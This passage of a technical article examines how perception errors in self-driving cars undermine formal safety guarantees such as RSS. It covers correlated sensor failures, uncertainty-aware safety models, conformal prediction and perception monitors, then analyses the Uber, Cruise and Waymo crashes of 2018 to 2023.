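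Developers often train and test perception software on recordings in which people have labeled the road users. If the labelers overlook pedestrians in wheelchairs, every subsystem trained on those labels may learn to miss these pedestrians too. A test against the same labels would then count the misses as correct.

Only one kind of sensor can provide some information. Neither radar nor lidar can tell a red traffic light from a green one, so a camera's reading of the light has to be checked with another camera or another algorithm that processes the same scene.

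Software engineers faced a similar question in the 1980s, when some hoped to make programs reliable by having several teams write the same program and choosing the output by vote. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in 1986 by running a million test cases on each of 27 programs that students at two universities had written independently from one specification. Most of the programs failed rarely or never, but they failed on the same cases much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Different people had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. Camera and radar software differ more than those programs did, because they start from different data, but the experiment is still a reason not to treat separate development teams as proof of independence.

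### Correlated errors in neural networks

Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks to recognize handwritten letters and small photographs, to test how independent the networks are. They varied whether the two networks had the same training data, structure and method of setting their initial values. They measured the correlation between the networks' errors, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that both always fail on the same images.

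For letters, the correlation was 0.71 when the networks had everything in common and 0.58 when they had nothing in common. For photographs, it was 0.73 and 0.65. Most of the drop came from using separate training data, and changing the structure or the initial values had almost no effect. In the letter test with nothing in common, each network was wrong about 10 percent of the time. When one was wrong, the other was also wrong about 62 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent if the errors had been independent.

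The researchers also trained networks to make different mistakes. This could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. To imitate different sensors, they showed networks the same three-dimensional digits from different directions. This lowered the correlation more effectively, but not enough to reduce the amount of test data needed as much as independence would.

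They caution that the results don't apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ far more than two views of a digit. The networks were also small and often wrong, whereas a perception subsystem in the RSS scheme makes a critical miss once in 100,000 hours. But at such low error rates, the correlation has to be extremely small. If p is the error rate of each of two subsystems and r is the correlation, both fail with probability of about

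rp + p².

The first term is larger unless r is smaller than p. If p is 0.00001, r must be below about 0.000007 to keep c below 1.7.

Gottschalk and colleagues show that even a small correlation between subsystems greatly increases the amount of test data needed. On their most favourable assumptions, a direct test of whether perception is safer than human drivers needs 1.5 trillion labelled images, at a cost of more than a trillion euros. Two independent subsystems would reduce this to 52 million images, but with a correlation of 0.01 they would need 37 billion.

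### Two channels at Mobileye

Mobileye now divides perception into two main subsystems, one that uses only cameras and one that uses radar and lidar. Each has to detect everything that matters for driving. The company says that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two subsystems' probabilities of missing it, which is true only if the two miss objects independently. It also adds redundancy within each subsystem. For example, one algorithm recognizes vehicles by their appearance in a single camera image, and another works out their position from several cameras.

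Most designs instead merge the data from all sensors into one picture of the surroundings. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* estimates that validating such a design takes hundreds of millions of hours of data for each software update, while validating separate channels takes tens of thousands of hours. The second figure is roughly the square root of the first, so the reduction again depends on the channels being independent.

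In *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, an article that the Edge AI and Vision Alliance republished, Mobileye argues that a car that drives on cameras alone is much harder to build than one that combines all its sensors. When channels are separate, each must work without information that the other has. The company has built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone, which at least shows that each channel can drive a car by itself.

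Two channels can't take a majority vote. If the car brakes whenever either channel reports a danger, it rarely misses one, but it also brakes for false detections from either channel. If it brakes only when both agree, it misses every danger that either channel misses. With three sensors, braking whenever any of them reports a danger triples the probability of needless braking, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, a report on a 2025 talk by Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua. Voting is also of little use for questions without a yes-or-no answer, such as where the edge of a lane is, because three subsystems may give three different positions.

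Mobileye's solution is called Primary/Guardian/Fallback. The primary subsystem gives an answer, the guardian checks whether it is valid, and the fallback supplies another answer if the guardian rejects the first. If only the primary is wrong, the guardian rejects its answer and the car uses the fallback's. If only the guardian is wrong, it rejects a correct answer, but the fallback's answer is also correct. Mobileye states in its annual report for 2025 that the system fails only if two subsystems fail at once. The majority vote has the same property, and both guarantees weaken if the subsystems share errors.

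The annual report describes the failure modes of Mobileye's new imaging radar as "almost fully independent" of those of its cameras. "Almost" allows for a c above 1, but the table shows how much the size of c matters. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's 2024 target of failing no more often than human drivers is easier to reach. If that meant one critical error per million hours, which is about the human rate of fatal accidents, c could be as high as 1,700 in the three-subsystem vote. Each subsystem could then repeat one in 60 of another's errors instead of one in 60,000. That degree of independence between cameras and radar is far more plausible.

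Waymo also uses cameras, lidar and radar, but its driving model merges their data early. The sensors can still make up for each other's weaknesses, but nobody can calculate the model's error rate by multiplying the error rates of separate channels. The onboard layer that checks Waymo's planned trajectories can catch a missed pedestrian only if it has information that the driving model lacks or has overlooked.

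A collision check could get such information from its own simple detector. The detector would only have to find that lidar or radar signals were coming back from something solid in the car's path, without recognizing it as a pedestrian or a trailer. It would therefore be less likely to share the main system's errors about unfamiliar objects, though it would still have trouble with fog and blocked views, and it might make the car brake for a floating plastic bag.

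### Counting only the errors that matter

Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, argues that developers judge perception too strictly when they count every error. Weast, who worked at Intel and led Mobileye's work on standards, would count a sensing error as a failure only if it could stop the car from following a safety model such as RSS. Missing an object 50 metres off the side of the road, for example, wouldn't count.

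Weast combines this definition with two independent channels, each of which fails once in 10,000 hours. The two would fail together once in 100 million hours, which is well beyond the goal of once in 10 million. This result is also sensitive to shared errors. If the second channel repeats just one in 100 of the first one's failures, they would fail together once in a million hours.

Weast is less concerned about ghosts, because needless braking causes no crash as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. But many drivers follow too closely. If each of Weast's channels also reported a dangerous ghost once in 10,000 hours, a car that brakes for either would brake hard for no reason about once every 5,000 hours.

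The paper also overstates how hard direct testing would be. It equates 10 million hours at 30 miles per hour with 30 billion miles, but the correct figure is 300 million. That looks within reach, since it is only 1.5 times Waymo's driverless mileage so far.

Judging errors by their effect on driving is sensible, and it lowers p for every subsystem because most errors are harmless. But it may raise c. A camera that loses a pedestrian for a single frame probably has a random glitch that radar doesn't share, and the car will hardly react differently. A miss long enough to cause a crash is more likely to have a lasting cause, such as fog or an object the software has never encountered, and such causes are more likely to affect the other sensors as well.

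## Safety models that account for perception error

Independent sensors can make perception errors rarer, but the proof still takes the object list as given. Researchers have also tried changing the theorem itself, so that it applies to a car whose perception is sometimes wrong. Each approach replaces the assumption of an accurate list with a different one:

| Approach | What perception supplies | What happens to it | Guarantee | New assumption |
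|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty-aware RSS | A set of possible situations, with a stated confidence | The car takes only actions that are safe in all of them | The action is safe with at least the stated probability | The stated confidence is correct |
| Perception contracts | An ordinary object list | A proof shows that the controller is safe for every list within agreed limits | No collision | Real perception stays within the limits |
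| Conformal prediction | An ordinary object list, plus a record of past errors | The planner enlarges each obstacle by a margin calculated from the record | The margin is large enough in a chosen share of cases | The road resembles the recorded cases |

### Actions that are safe in every possible world

*PURSS* (2020), by Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, extends RSS to account for uncertainty in perception. The name is short for perceptual uncertainty-aware RSS. The perception system outputs a set of possible descriptions of the surroundings and a confidence level, which is the probability that the true description is in the set. A speed becomes a range of speeds, and "pedestrian" may become "pedestrian or cyclist". The car may take an action only if RSS permits it under every description in the set. If the true description is in the set, the action is safe, so the probability of a safe action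 is at least the confidence level.

For example, suppose a car is travelling at 14 metres per second and perception detects somebody 31 metres ahead. It gives a probability of 96 percent that this is a pedestrian, 3.95 percent that it is a cyclist, and 0.05 percent that it is something else. As in the earlier examples, pedestrians move at no more than 2 metres per second and cyclists at no more than 8. The distance rule that Mitsch and colleagues proved for robots, used here in place of RSS, requires these gaps:

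| Action in the next cycle | Gap needed for a pedestrian | Gap needed for a cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 20.1 m | 32.8 m |
| Hold speed | 19.6 m | 32.2 m |
| Brake fully | 18 m | 30 m |

At 95 percent confidence, the set needs to contain only the pedestrian, so the car may take any of the three actions. Raising the level to 99.9 percent means the set must also contain the cyclist, and the car has to brake. In most such cases, the car will have braked for a pedestrian when it could safely have moved closer.

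The timing of the uncertainty also matters. If the set of possibilities contains only a pedestrian until the gap is 25 metres and then adds a cyclist as an alternative, no action is safe in both cases, because even full braking needs 30 metres. So a guarantee for a whole journey requires that the set be correct at each moment and that it never suddenly grow to include a danger the car no longer has room to avoid.

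Uncertain measurements work the same way. In an example by Salay and colleagues, perception measures the front car's speed as 30 metres per second with a standard deviation of 1. If the rear car is also travelling at 30 metres per second and the other values are those of the main RSS example, the safe distance grows with the confidence level:

| Confidence level | Possible speeds of the front car | Safe distance |
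|---|---|---|
| Speed known exactly | 30 m/s | 79.1 m |
| 68 percent | 29 to 31 m/s | 82.8 m |
| 95 percent | 28 to 32 m/s | 86.4 m |
| 99.9999998 percent | 24 to 36 m/s | 99.4 m |

As with the fixed margin for speed errors, only the lowest speed in each range affects the distance. The last row extends the example to six standard deviations, which requires about 20 extra metres. This gives near-certainty only if the errors follow a bell curve far beyond the range a developer could check. A tracker that briefly confuses two vehicles can get the speed wrong by much more than 6 metres per second.

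The confidence required of perception can depend on the consequences of an error. Czarnecki's *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving* separates the question of whether something is blocking the lane from the question of what it is. In his example, the probability of error can be at most one in a billion for the first question, but one in 10,000 is acceptable for telling a moving vehicle from a fixed obstacle. A car that is sure something is blocking the lane but unsure what it is can stop instead of following it.

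The first requirement also specifies that distances must always be accurate to 5 centimetres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already considered an error of 10 centimetres unrealistically small at long range. Czarnecki concluded in these 2019 slides that nobody could yet assure machine learning to the level that collision avoidance needs. He saw its use in anticipating risks further ahead.

### What a stated confidence is worth

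A perception system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* describes the usual test. Developers collect the pedestrian detections with a stated confidence between, say, 80 and 90 percent and count how many are correct. If only 70 percent are, the system is overconfident, and a safety guarantee based on its confidence is too optimistic by the same amount.

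Neural networks are often overconfident. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, warn that a network can be wrong with high confidence, so developers can't use its raw confidence scores to detect failures. They can correct the scores with test data, but the correction may fail when conditions change. Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, propose setting safety requirements on uncertainty itself and tracing what influences it. Known causes of uncertainty include poor labels and training data that leave out some of the situations a car will meet.

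Even with perfect calibration, the guarantee applies to each decision separately. At a confidence level of 95 percent and ten decisions a second, the true world is outside the set about once every two seconds. Most of these errors are harmless, but the theorem doesn't identify which ones are. To reach one accident per billion hours from this bound alone, the probability of leaving out the true world would have to be below about 3 in 100 trillion per decision. Koopman and colleagues kept probabilities out of the RSS equations partly because of this kind of problem, fearing that they would lose much of the benefit of a provable rule.

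In *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (2022), Bernhard, Hart and colleagues enlarge the RSS distances until the total probability that the car needs a still larger distance falls below an acceptable level. The designer chooses that level, but the probabilities still come from perception.

The set can also omit the true world because perception never generated it as a candidate. If the detector picks up no sign of a pedestrian, every world in the set may be one without a pedestrian. *SafeCommit* (2026), a paper about when software agents may safely act, treats this as a separate source of error. If m is the probability that the true world is not among the candidates, and α is the probability that it is a candidate but is left out of the set, then the action is unsafe with probability at most α + m. If a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000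 without picking up any sign of them, reducing α to one in a million hardly changes the total.

### Deriving a cautious controller automatically

PURSS requires engineers to adapt the safety rules by hand. Kobayashi, Salay and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty*, automated this step for models written in Event-B. Hasuo, a co-author, describes it as a more general version of the method behind PURSS. Their software takes a controller that is safe with perfect perception, together with a description of the possible errors, and does three things:

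1. It gives the model two copies of the state, one true and one perceived. The controller reads the perceived copy, but its actions change the true one.
2. For every perceived state, it works out which true states are possible and what the original controller would do in each.
3. It allows only actions that are safe in all of those states.

The worked example is a pool heater that must keep the water between 30 and 40 °C, using a thermometer that may be wrong by up to 3 degrees. If the water is at 32 and the thermometer reads 29, the original controller may heat it by 11 degrees, to 43. The repaired controller allows for any true temperature from 26 to 32, so it heats the water by 4 to 8 degrees, which is safe for every temperature in that range.

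Kobayashi and colleagues then added an energy-saving rule: if the water is already warm enough, the controller may change its temperature by at most 4 degrees. The repaired controller can tolerate a thermometer error of only 2 degrees if it has to obey every rule that might apply, but 5 degrees if it may break the energy-saving rule when in doubt. If the error is larger than 5 degrees, no action is safe, because the range of possible temperatures is wider than the range of permitted ones. The developer then needs a better thermometer or a looser safety requirement.

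A carmaker could use the same calculation to find how inaccurate a sensor can be while still leaving its cars a safe action. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* shows that RSS rules can be written in Event-B. But the repair method works only on models that change in discrete steps. It also assumes that the sensor error never exceeds the stated limit and that the car takes a new measurement after every action, so that errors don't accumulate.

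### Perception contracts

A perception contract states, for each true situation, which outputs perception may give. If x is the true state, the contract M assigns it a set of permitted outputs M(x). Let R be a set of states that contains no collisions. The contract must meet two conditions:

- **Conformance:** in every state x in R, and in all the weather and lighting that the contract covers, the output of the real perception system lies in M(x).
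- **Correctness:** from every state x in R, the controller's response to any output in M(x) leads to another state in R.

The safety proof is then short and uses R as the loop invariant. If the car is in R, perception gives one of the permitted outputs, and the controller's response to that output keeps the car in R.

The braking example shows what a contract can look like. At 14 metres per second, the car can safely hold its speed for another cycle if the true gap to the standing pedestrian is more than 15.4 metres. Suppose the controller holds its speed only if the listed gap is more than 16.4 metres or the list is empty. This contract is then enough at that speed:

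| True gap to the pedestrian | What perception may output |
|---|---|
| More than 15.4 m | Anything, including an empty list |
| 15.4 m or less | The pedestrian, listed no more than 1 m too far away |

The contract turns "perception must be accurate" into a requirement that engineers can test. It ignores harmless errors and, unlike a fixed error bound, can specify exactly where missing an object is unacceptable. But it doesn't ensure that the detector finds the pedestrian at 15 metres. Engineers can check correctness with a theorem prover, but they need tests to support the claim that the detector conforms to the contract.

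Researchers usually fit a contract to data. They run the perception system in situations where they know the true state, record its outputs, and choose sets wide enough to contain them. Wider sets make conformance more likely but correctness harder to prove, since the controller must work for more outputs. Researchers have used these contracts to verify a camera-based lane-keeping system and the automatic landing of a drone. For lane keeping, they verified correctness rigorously but could only test conformance on data.

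### Correcting perception while the car drives

The contract specifies what perception may output in a known situation, but a moving car has only the output and must infer which situations could have produced it. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, by Miao, Darir and Mitra, therefore inverts the contract by estimating the set of possible true states for each output. The method then picks the riskiest state in that set that also lies in R, and the controller acts as if that state were real.

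The car stays safe if the set contains the true state and any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. The second condition is plausible for following distance, since a car that brakes early enough for a gap of 20 metres also brakes early enough for 25. It is less convincing for steering, since a car near the left edge of its lane and one near the right edge may be equally at risk but have to steer in opposite directions.

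Miao and colleagues tested the method in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, on a car that keeps its lane and follows another vehicle. Two neural networks detected the vehicle ahead and the lane markings. In emergencies, the controller used the RSS formula to decide when to brake. The researchers combined three roads, three steering methods and six kinds of weather, from clear skies to heavy fog and rain, into 54 scenarios.

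With perfect perception, the car completed all 54 tests safely. With the real detectors and the same controllers, it was safe only in the nine tests with clear weather. In the other 45, it hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane, and the RSS formula did not protect it from the detectors' errors.

To fit their sets, the researchers recorded three hours of simulated driving on the same three roads in 20 kinds of weather and collected 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs. They then trained a Bayesian neural network, which gives a range of answers instead of one, to estimate the true state from the output. With this correction, the car was safe in 33 of the 45 failed scenarios and remained safe in the nine that were already safe without it.

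In the scenarios that the method kept safe, the car took on average 2.8 percent longer than with perfect perception. So the correction made the car only slightly more cautious when it worked, but this average excludes the 12 scenarios where it failed.

In all 12 failures, the true state was outside the fitted set at some point, so the theorem, which requires conformance, didn't apply. On new test data, the set contained the true state 91.2 percent of the time, which means the proof's premise was false for about one output in 11. Some controllers also seem to tolerate errors outside the contract better than others. Nine of the 12 failures occurred with one steering method and three with another. The third method was safe in all 15 bad-weather scenarios, even though it used the same detectors and fitted sets.

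Miao and colleagues point out that any method of fitting the sets to data would have the same problem. More data would probably raise the figure from 91.2 percent, but the theorem applies only at 100 percent.

### Margins with a statistical guarantee

Conformal prediction accepts that no fitted set is perfect and instead controls how often it fails. It needs a detector and a calibration set, a collection of cases in which the truth is known. To get a margin that is large enough with probability 1 − α, developers take these steps:

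1. They run the detector on n calibration cases and measure each error, for example how far the detected position is from the true one.
2. They sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. They take the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the margin.

With 999 cases and α = 0.01, the margin is the 990th smallest error. If that is 0.8 metres, the planner treats every obstacle as 0.8 metres larger in all directions. A new error then has at least a 99 percent probability of being within the margin. This holds whether or not the errors follow a bell curve and however the detector works, provided the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases and so is no more likely than they are to have a large error.

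A smaller failure probability α requires more data. With fewer than 1/α − 1 labelled calibration cases, there is no finite margin, so a failure probability of one in a million requires at least 999,999 cases. Showing that failures are rare still takes extensive testing, although the statistics are simpler.

*Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses conformal prediction to enlarge the regions where a robot detects obstacles until they contain the real ones at the chosen rate. A safety controller then keeps the robot out of those regions. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026) applies the method to the predicted movements of obstacles around a robot that balances on a ball. The predictions are based on each obstacle keeping its current velocity. They get less accurate further into the future because people turn or change speed,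 so each future moment has its own margin.

### One frame, one fog bank, one missed object

The 99 percent is an average over all cases, so results may be poor in some of them. If nine frames in ten are in daylight and the margin is always large enough in those, it can be too small in 10 percent of the night-time frames and still reach 99 percent overall. Calibrating separately for each condition helps if the car can detect the current condition and the developers have enough data for it.

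*Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) describes a form of conformal prediction whose margin depends on the context. Standard conformal prediction uses one margin for all surroundings and noise levels, which may be too cautious in an easy place and too small in a difficult one. The researchers tested planners in five simulated environments, with 1,250 trials for each method, and deliberately degraded perception. Lidar missed glass 18.8 percent of the time, 57.5 percent of the obstacles were partly hidden, and the robot's estimate of its own position drifted with a standard deviation of half a metre.

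Any margin around detected objects is of limited use when the detector misses glass. If developers count a miss as an infinitely large error and require a margin that covers 95 percent of glass obstacles, a miss rate of 18.8 percent makes the margin infinite. If they leave missed obstacles out of the calibration, the margin is finite, but its guarantee doesn't cover those obstacles. They can instead lower the detector's threshold until it misses few enough real obstacles in the calibration set, but this causes more false detections and therefore more unnecessary braking.

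*KEPT* (2026), which plans routes for robots with degraded sensors, marks cells on a map as off limits and notes that a guarantee for each cell doesn't establish one for a whole trip. If a route crosses 100 cells, each with a 99 percent chance of being marked correctly, and the errors are independent, the entire route is correct only 37 percent of the time. The paper also observes that earlier planners with conformal regions left out the braking distance to a region that moves when the map changes. A region can therefore appear where the car no longer has room to stop, as in the example of late doubt about a cyclist.

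One remedy is to calibrate on whole runs. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses the first unsafe state in each run, so its guarantee covers the whole run. But each run then counts as only one case. After 999 recorded trips, the lowest failure rate that can be claimed is one trip in 1,000, which is far worse than the record of human drivers.

These guarantees also depend on where a company drives. If it calibrates in Phoenix and then expands to a snowy city, the new cases come from a different source than the calibration data, and the guaranteed percentage does not apply until the company collects new data.

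### Monitors that judge the detector

If the margins and confidence levels apply only in familiar conditions, the car needs a way to detect when conditions are unfamiliar. A perception monitor estimates during driving whether the detector's output is trustworthy, whereas ModelPlex assumes it is.

The planner in *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (2026) ignores its detector when the measured uncertainty is too high and treats all possible states as equally likely. This method is sensitive to the exact cut-off, so the paper also offers a version that gives the detector less weight as uncertainty rises and none above 0.5. Both versions need an uncertainty measure that rises when the detector is wrong.

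Many perception monitors look for images that differ from the training data. This can catch a dog on the road if the detector has no class for dogs, or a truck lying on its side. But Ferreira and colleagues point out that such a difference doesn't reliably show whether an image is dangerous, and they recommend judging monitors by how well they catch wrong outputs. Stopping for everything a laser sensor picks up would avoid the need for classification, but they consider this too restrictive for normal driving.

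Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, measured how much several monitors would help. They ran the object detector YOLOv5 on images from BDD100k, a public collection of driving scenes. They then trained monitors to predict its errors from the weather, type of road, time of day and image quality. In the main test, a monitor had to flag images in which the detector missed a stopped car in the vehicle's path. The percentages below are shares of all test images:

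| Monitor | Dangerous misses flagged | Dangerous misses overlooked | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43% |
| Naive Bayes classifier | 0.22% | 0.35% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 0.11% | 0.38% | 40% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 77% |
| The researchers' own monitor | 0% | 0.50% | 3% |

The neural network caught about 85 percent of the dangerous misses, but it also raised false alarms in 77 percent of the images. A car that slowed down or called for a driver at every alarm would be useless. Salvi and colleagues' own monitor rarely intervened and caught none of the dangerous misses. They attribute this to having already excluded the conditions in which the detector was unreliable, which left little room for improvement. The test set contained only about a dozen dangerous misses, so the differences between monitors are uncertain. The naive Bayes classifier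 and the decision tree did about as well as random guessing at flagging any missed object.

This is less surprising given that the monitors used weather and brightness, which indicate whether a scene is difficult but not whether the detector has just missed a particular car. The monitors' main advantage is that people can understand the result. Salvi and colleagues turned their monitor's rules into a written list of conditions in which the detector may operate. The list excludes, for example, certain very dark city streets at night.

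They also tried to calculate how safe the detector is within those conditions. They put the rate of missed objects at 23 percent per frame and assumed a stopped car every 500 metres. If every miss caused a crash, a car driving at 40 km/h and processing ten frames a second would crash about once every three minutes. This assumption is deliberately cautious, because a crash in their scenario takes 14 missed frames in a row. If the misses were independent, the probability of 14 in a row would be about one in a billion. But a detector that misses a car in one frame is likely to miss it in the next, since the picture has hardly changed. The true crash rate lies somewhere between these extremes, and it can't be worked out from a collection of separate images.

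## Five crashes traced to the assumption that failed

To learn which of a detector's misses end in a crash, one has to work backwards from crashes, because a collection of images can show only how often the detector misses a car. Official documents describe five collisions from 2018 to 2023 in enough detail to do this. An Uber test car caused one, and robotaxis from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, caused or took part in two. In the other two, Waymo robotaxis hit the same towed pickup truck a few minutes apart.

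A self-driving system can fail at five stages. Detection registers that an object is there, and classification identifies what it is. Tracking links detections over time, which gives the object's speed. Prediction estimates where the object will go, and in the decision stage the planner chooses what the car does. The first three stages produce the object list, so the perception assumption covers them. RSS doesn't depend on correct predictions or decisions, because it replaces prediction with a worst case and overrides dangerous decisions.

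| Collision | What worked | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, March 2018 | Detection | Classification, tracking, prediction and decision |
| Cruise, San Francisco, March 2023 | Detection of the bus ahead | Prediction |
| Cruise, San Francisco, October 2023 | Detection, classification and tracking, until another car hit the pedestrian | Prediction, then tracking, then the decision to drive on |
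| Waymo, Phoenix, December 2023 (two collisions) | Detection, as far as is known | Prediction |

The official documents describe what the cars did but not what RSS would have required, so all comparisons with RSS below are inferences from the documents' figures. They use the values from the main RSS example: a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of up to 2 m/s², and braking at 4 m/s² by the rear car and up to 8 m/s² by the front car.

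### The pedestrian whom Uber's software kept reclassifying

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo SUV, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (20 metres per second) before the crash and hit her at 39 mph.

The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed what the software had believed about her from the SUV's own data:

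| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's path |
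| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash and tracked her until the end. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time her class changed, the software also discarded her earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was moving and treated her as stationary. When the class stayed the same for a moment, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It never predicted that she would walk across the road.

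Uber's software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but, by design, took no action for one second. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. During the delay, the software was supposed to verify the hazard, or the human operator was supposed to take over. But the software didn't alert the operator, who was looking down and, according to her phone records, streaming a television show.

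After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision without exceeding its limits on braking rate (7 m/s²) and on how quickly braking could build up. It couldn't, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

With an accurate object list, an RSS-type check would have prevented this crash. Suppose Herzberg was walking at 1.5 metres per second. With the acceleration and braking that the RSS paper assumes for pedestrians, she could have gone another 2.6 metres before stopping. She came that close to the SUV's path about 3.2 seconds before impact, when the SUV was about 60 metres away. For a car travelling at 20 metres per second, the safe distance from something that isn't moving along the road is 65.4 metres, so the check would have required the SUV to brake at once. If it had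 braked at 7 m/s² after half a second, it would have stopped about 20 metres short of her.

With the list the software actually had, the same check would have found a vehicle or an unknown object in the next lane, either parked or moving with the traffic. RSS lets a car drive past either, so it would have permitted 44 mph until the last second and a half.

A verified planner could still have made the crash less severe. A proof would count the one second of suppressed braking as response time, just like a one-second failure to detect her, so Uber would have had to remove the delay or make its cars keep much longer distances. Based on the recorded speeds, the SUV was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the emergency began. If it had immediately braked at 7 m/s², it would have hit her at about 17 mph instead of 39 mph. The police calculated that the SUV could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road,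 which might have been just enough to stop before hitting her.

The object list could also have been good enough without classifying her correctly. The sensors kept measuring where she was, and comparing those positions would have shown that she was crossing the road. A safety check that kept its own record of her positions, regardless of how she was classified, would have had the information it needed. So would a check like PURSS, if its set of possibilities had included a pedestrian or a cyclist crossing the road. But that set would have come from software that did not include the possibility of a person crossing there.

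Uber had switched off the SUV's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated how the factory system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's path. It avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. This is good evidence that a simple braking rule would have been enough if perception had worked. But the simulation also assumed correct perception, because it used ideal sensors, so it can't show whether the system would have recognized a person pushing a bicycle at night.

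After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when it reclassifies the object, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

### A bus and a towed pickup

The three collisions with vehicles had simpler causes. On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated bus, with two sections joined by a flexible connection. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car first detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop. Then the rear section hid the front one, and the bus slowed. The software treated the hidden front section as still moving forward and predicted that it would pull the rear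 section along, so the car braked too late.

The car hit the bus at about 10 mph, and nobody was hurt. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* explains that the car reacted to the predicted movement of the front section, which it could no longer see, rather than to the actual movement of the rear section right in front of it.

RSS would have required the car to keep a safe distance from the rear of the bus, whatever the software expected the bus to do next. If the object list had the correct position and speed for the rear section, RSS would have required the same braking in the scene the software perceived as in the real one, and a verified planner would have prevented the crash.

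The filing doesn't make clear whether the listed speed was right. If the software used the imagined front section to calculate the speed of the whole bus, the error would have reached the safety check too. Cruise gave no speeds or distances for the approach, but suppose both vehicles were travelling at 9 metres per second (20 mph). The safe distance is 12.2 metres behind a bus moving at that speed and 17.3 metres behind a stationary one. If the bus had stopped while the list still showed it moving at that speed, the check would have intervened 5 metres too late. A car that then did only the minimum RSS requires would have hit the bus at about 14 mph.

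Cruise updated its cars within two days and filed a recall covering 300 copies of the software. A recall of driving software is a formal notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety. It usually doesn't take any cars off the road, and the company often sends out the corrected software before filing the notice.

Waymo's two collisions happened in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was driving straight ahead in the middle turn lane, pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup's wheels were turned, so it stuck out at an angle into the next lane. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a robotaxi in that lane came up from behind and touched the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second robotaxi touched the pickup in the same way.

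Both robotaxis had mispredicted how the pickup would move. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes this to the truck and the pickup pointing in different directions. Waymo hasn't published what movement the software predicted. The software may have predicted that the pickup would travel in a direction suggested by its angle, and so leave the lane.

RSS would have treated the pickup as a vehicle ahead as long as any part of it was in the robotaxi's lane. If both were travelling at 10 metres per second, the robotaxi would have had to stay 14.1 metres behind. Waymo reports that the relative speeds were low, so the gap probably closed slowly and even gentle braking would have kept the vehicles apart. As with the bus, a verified planner would probably have prevented both collisions if it had been given the pickup's correct position and current speed. If the tracker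 had already used the pickup's angle to estimate its speed or direction, an RSS-type check would have relied on the same wrong estimate.

This protection works only if the check ignores the planner's predictions. A check that tests whether the car's path crosses the predicted paths of other vehicles restricts the car less than RSS, because it doesn't assume that every vehicle may brake hard, but it would have approved all three of these manoeuvres.

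The second Phoenix collision shows that one rare situation can cause more than one crash. Waymo called the situation exceptionally rare, and it may well be, but all 444 cars covered by the recall ran software with the same flaw, so any robotaxi that came up behind the tow truck could fail the same way. Neither of the two cars that crashed was carrying passengers, and nobody was injured. Waymo began updating its cars nine days later, finished in January and filed the recall in February.

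### A pedestrian thrown into a robotaxi's lane

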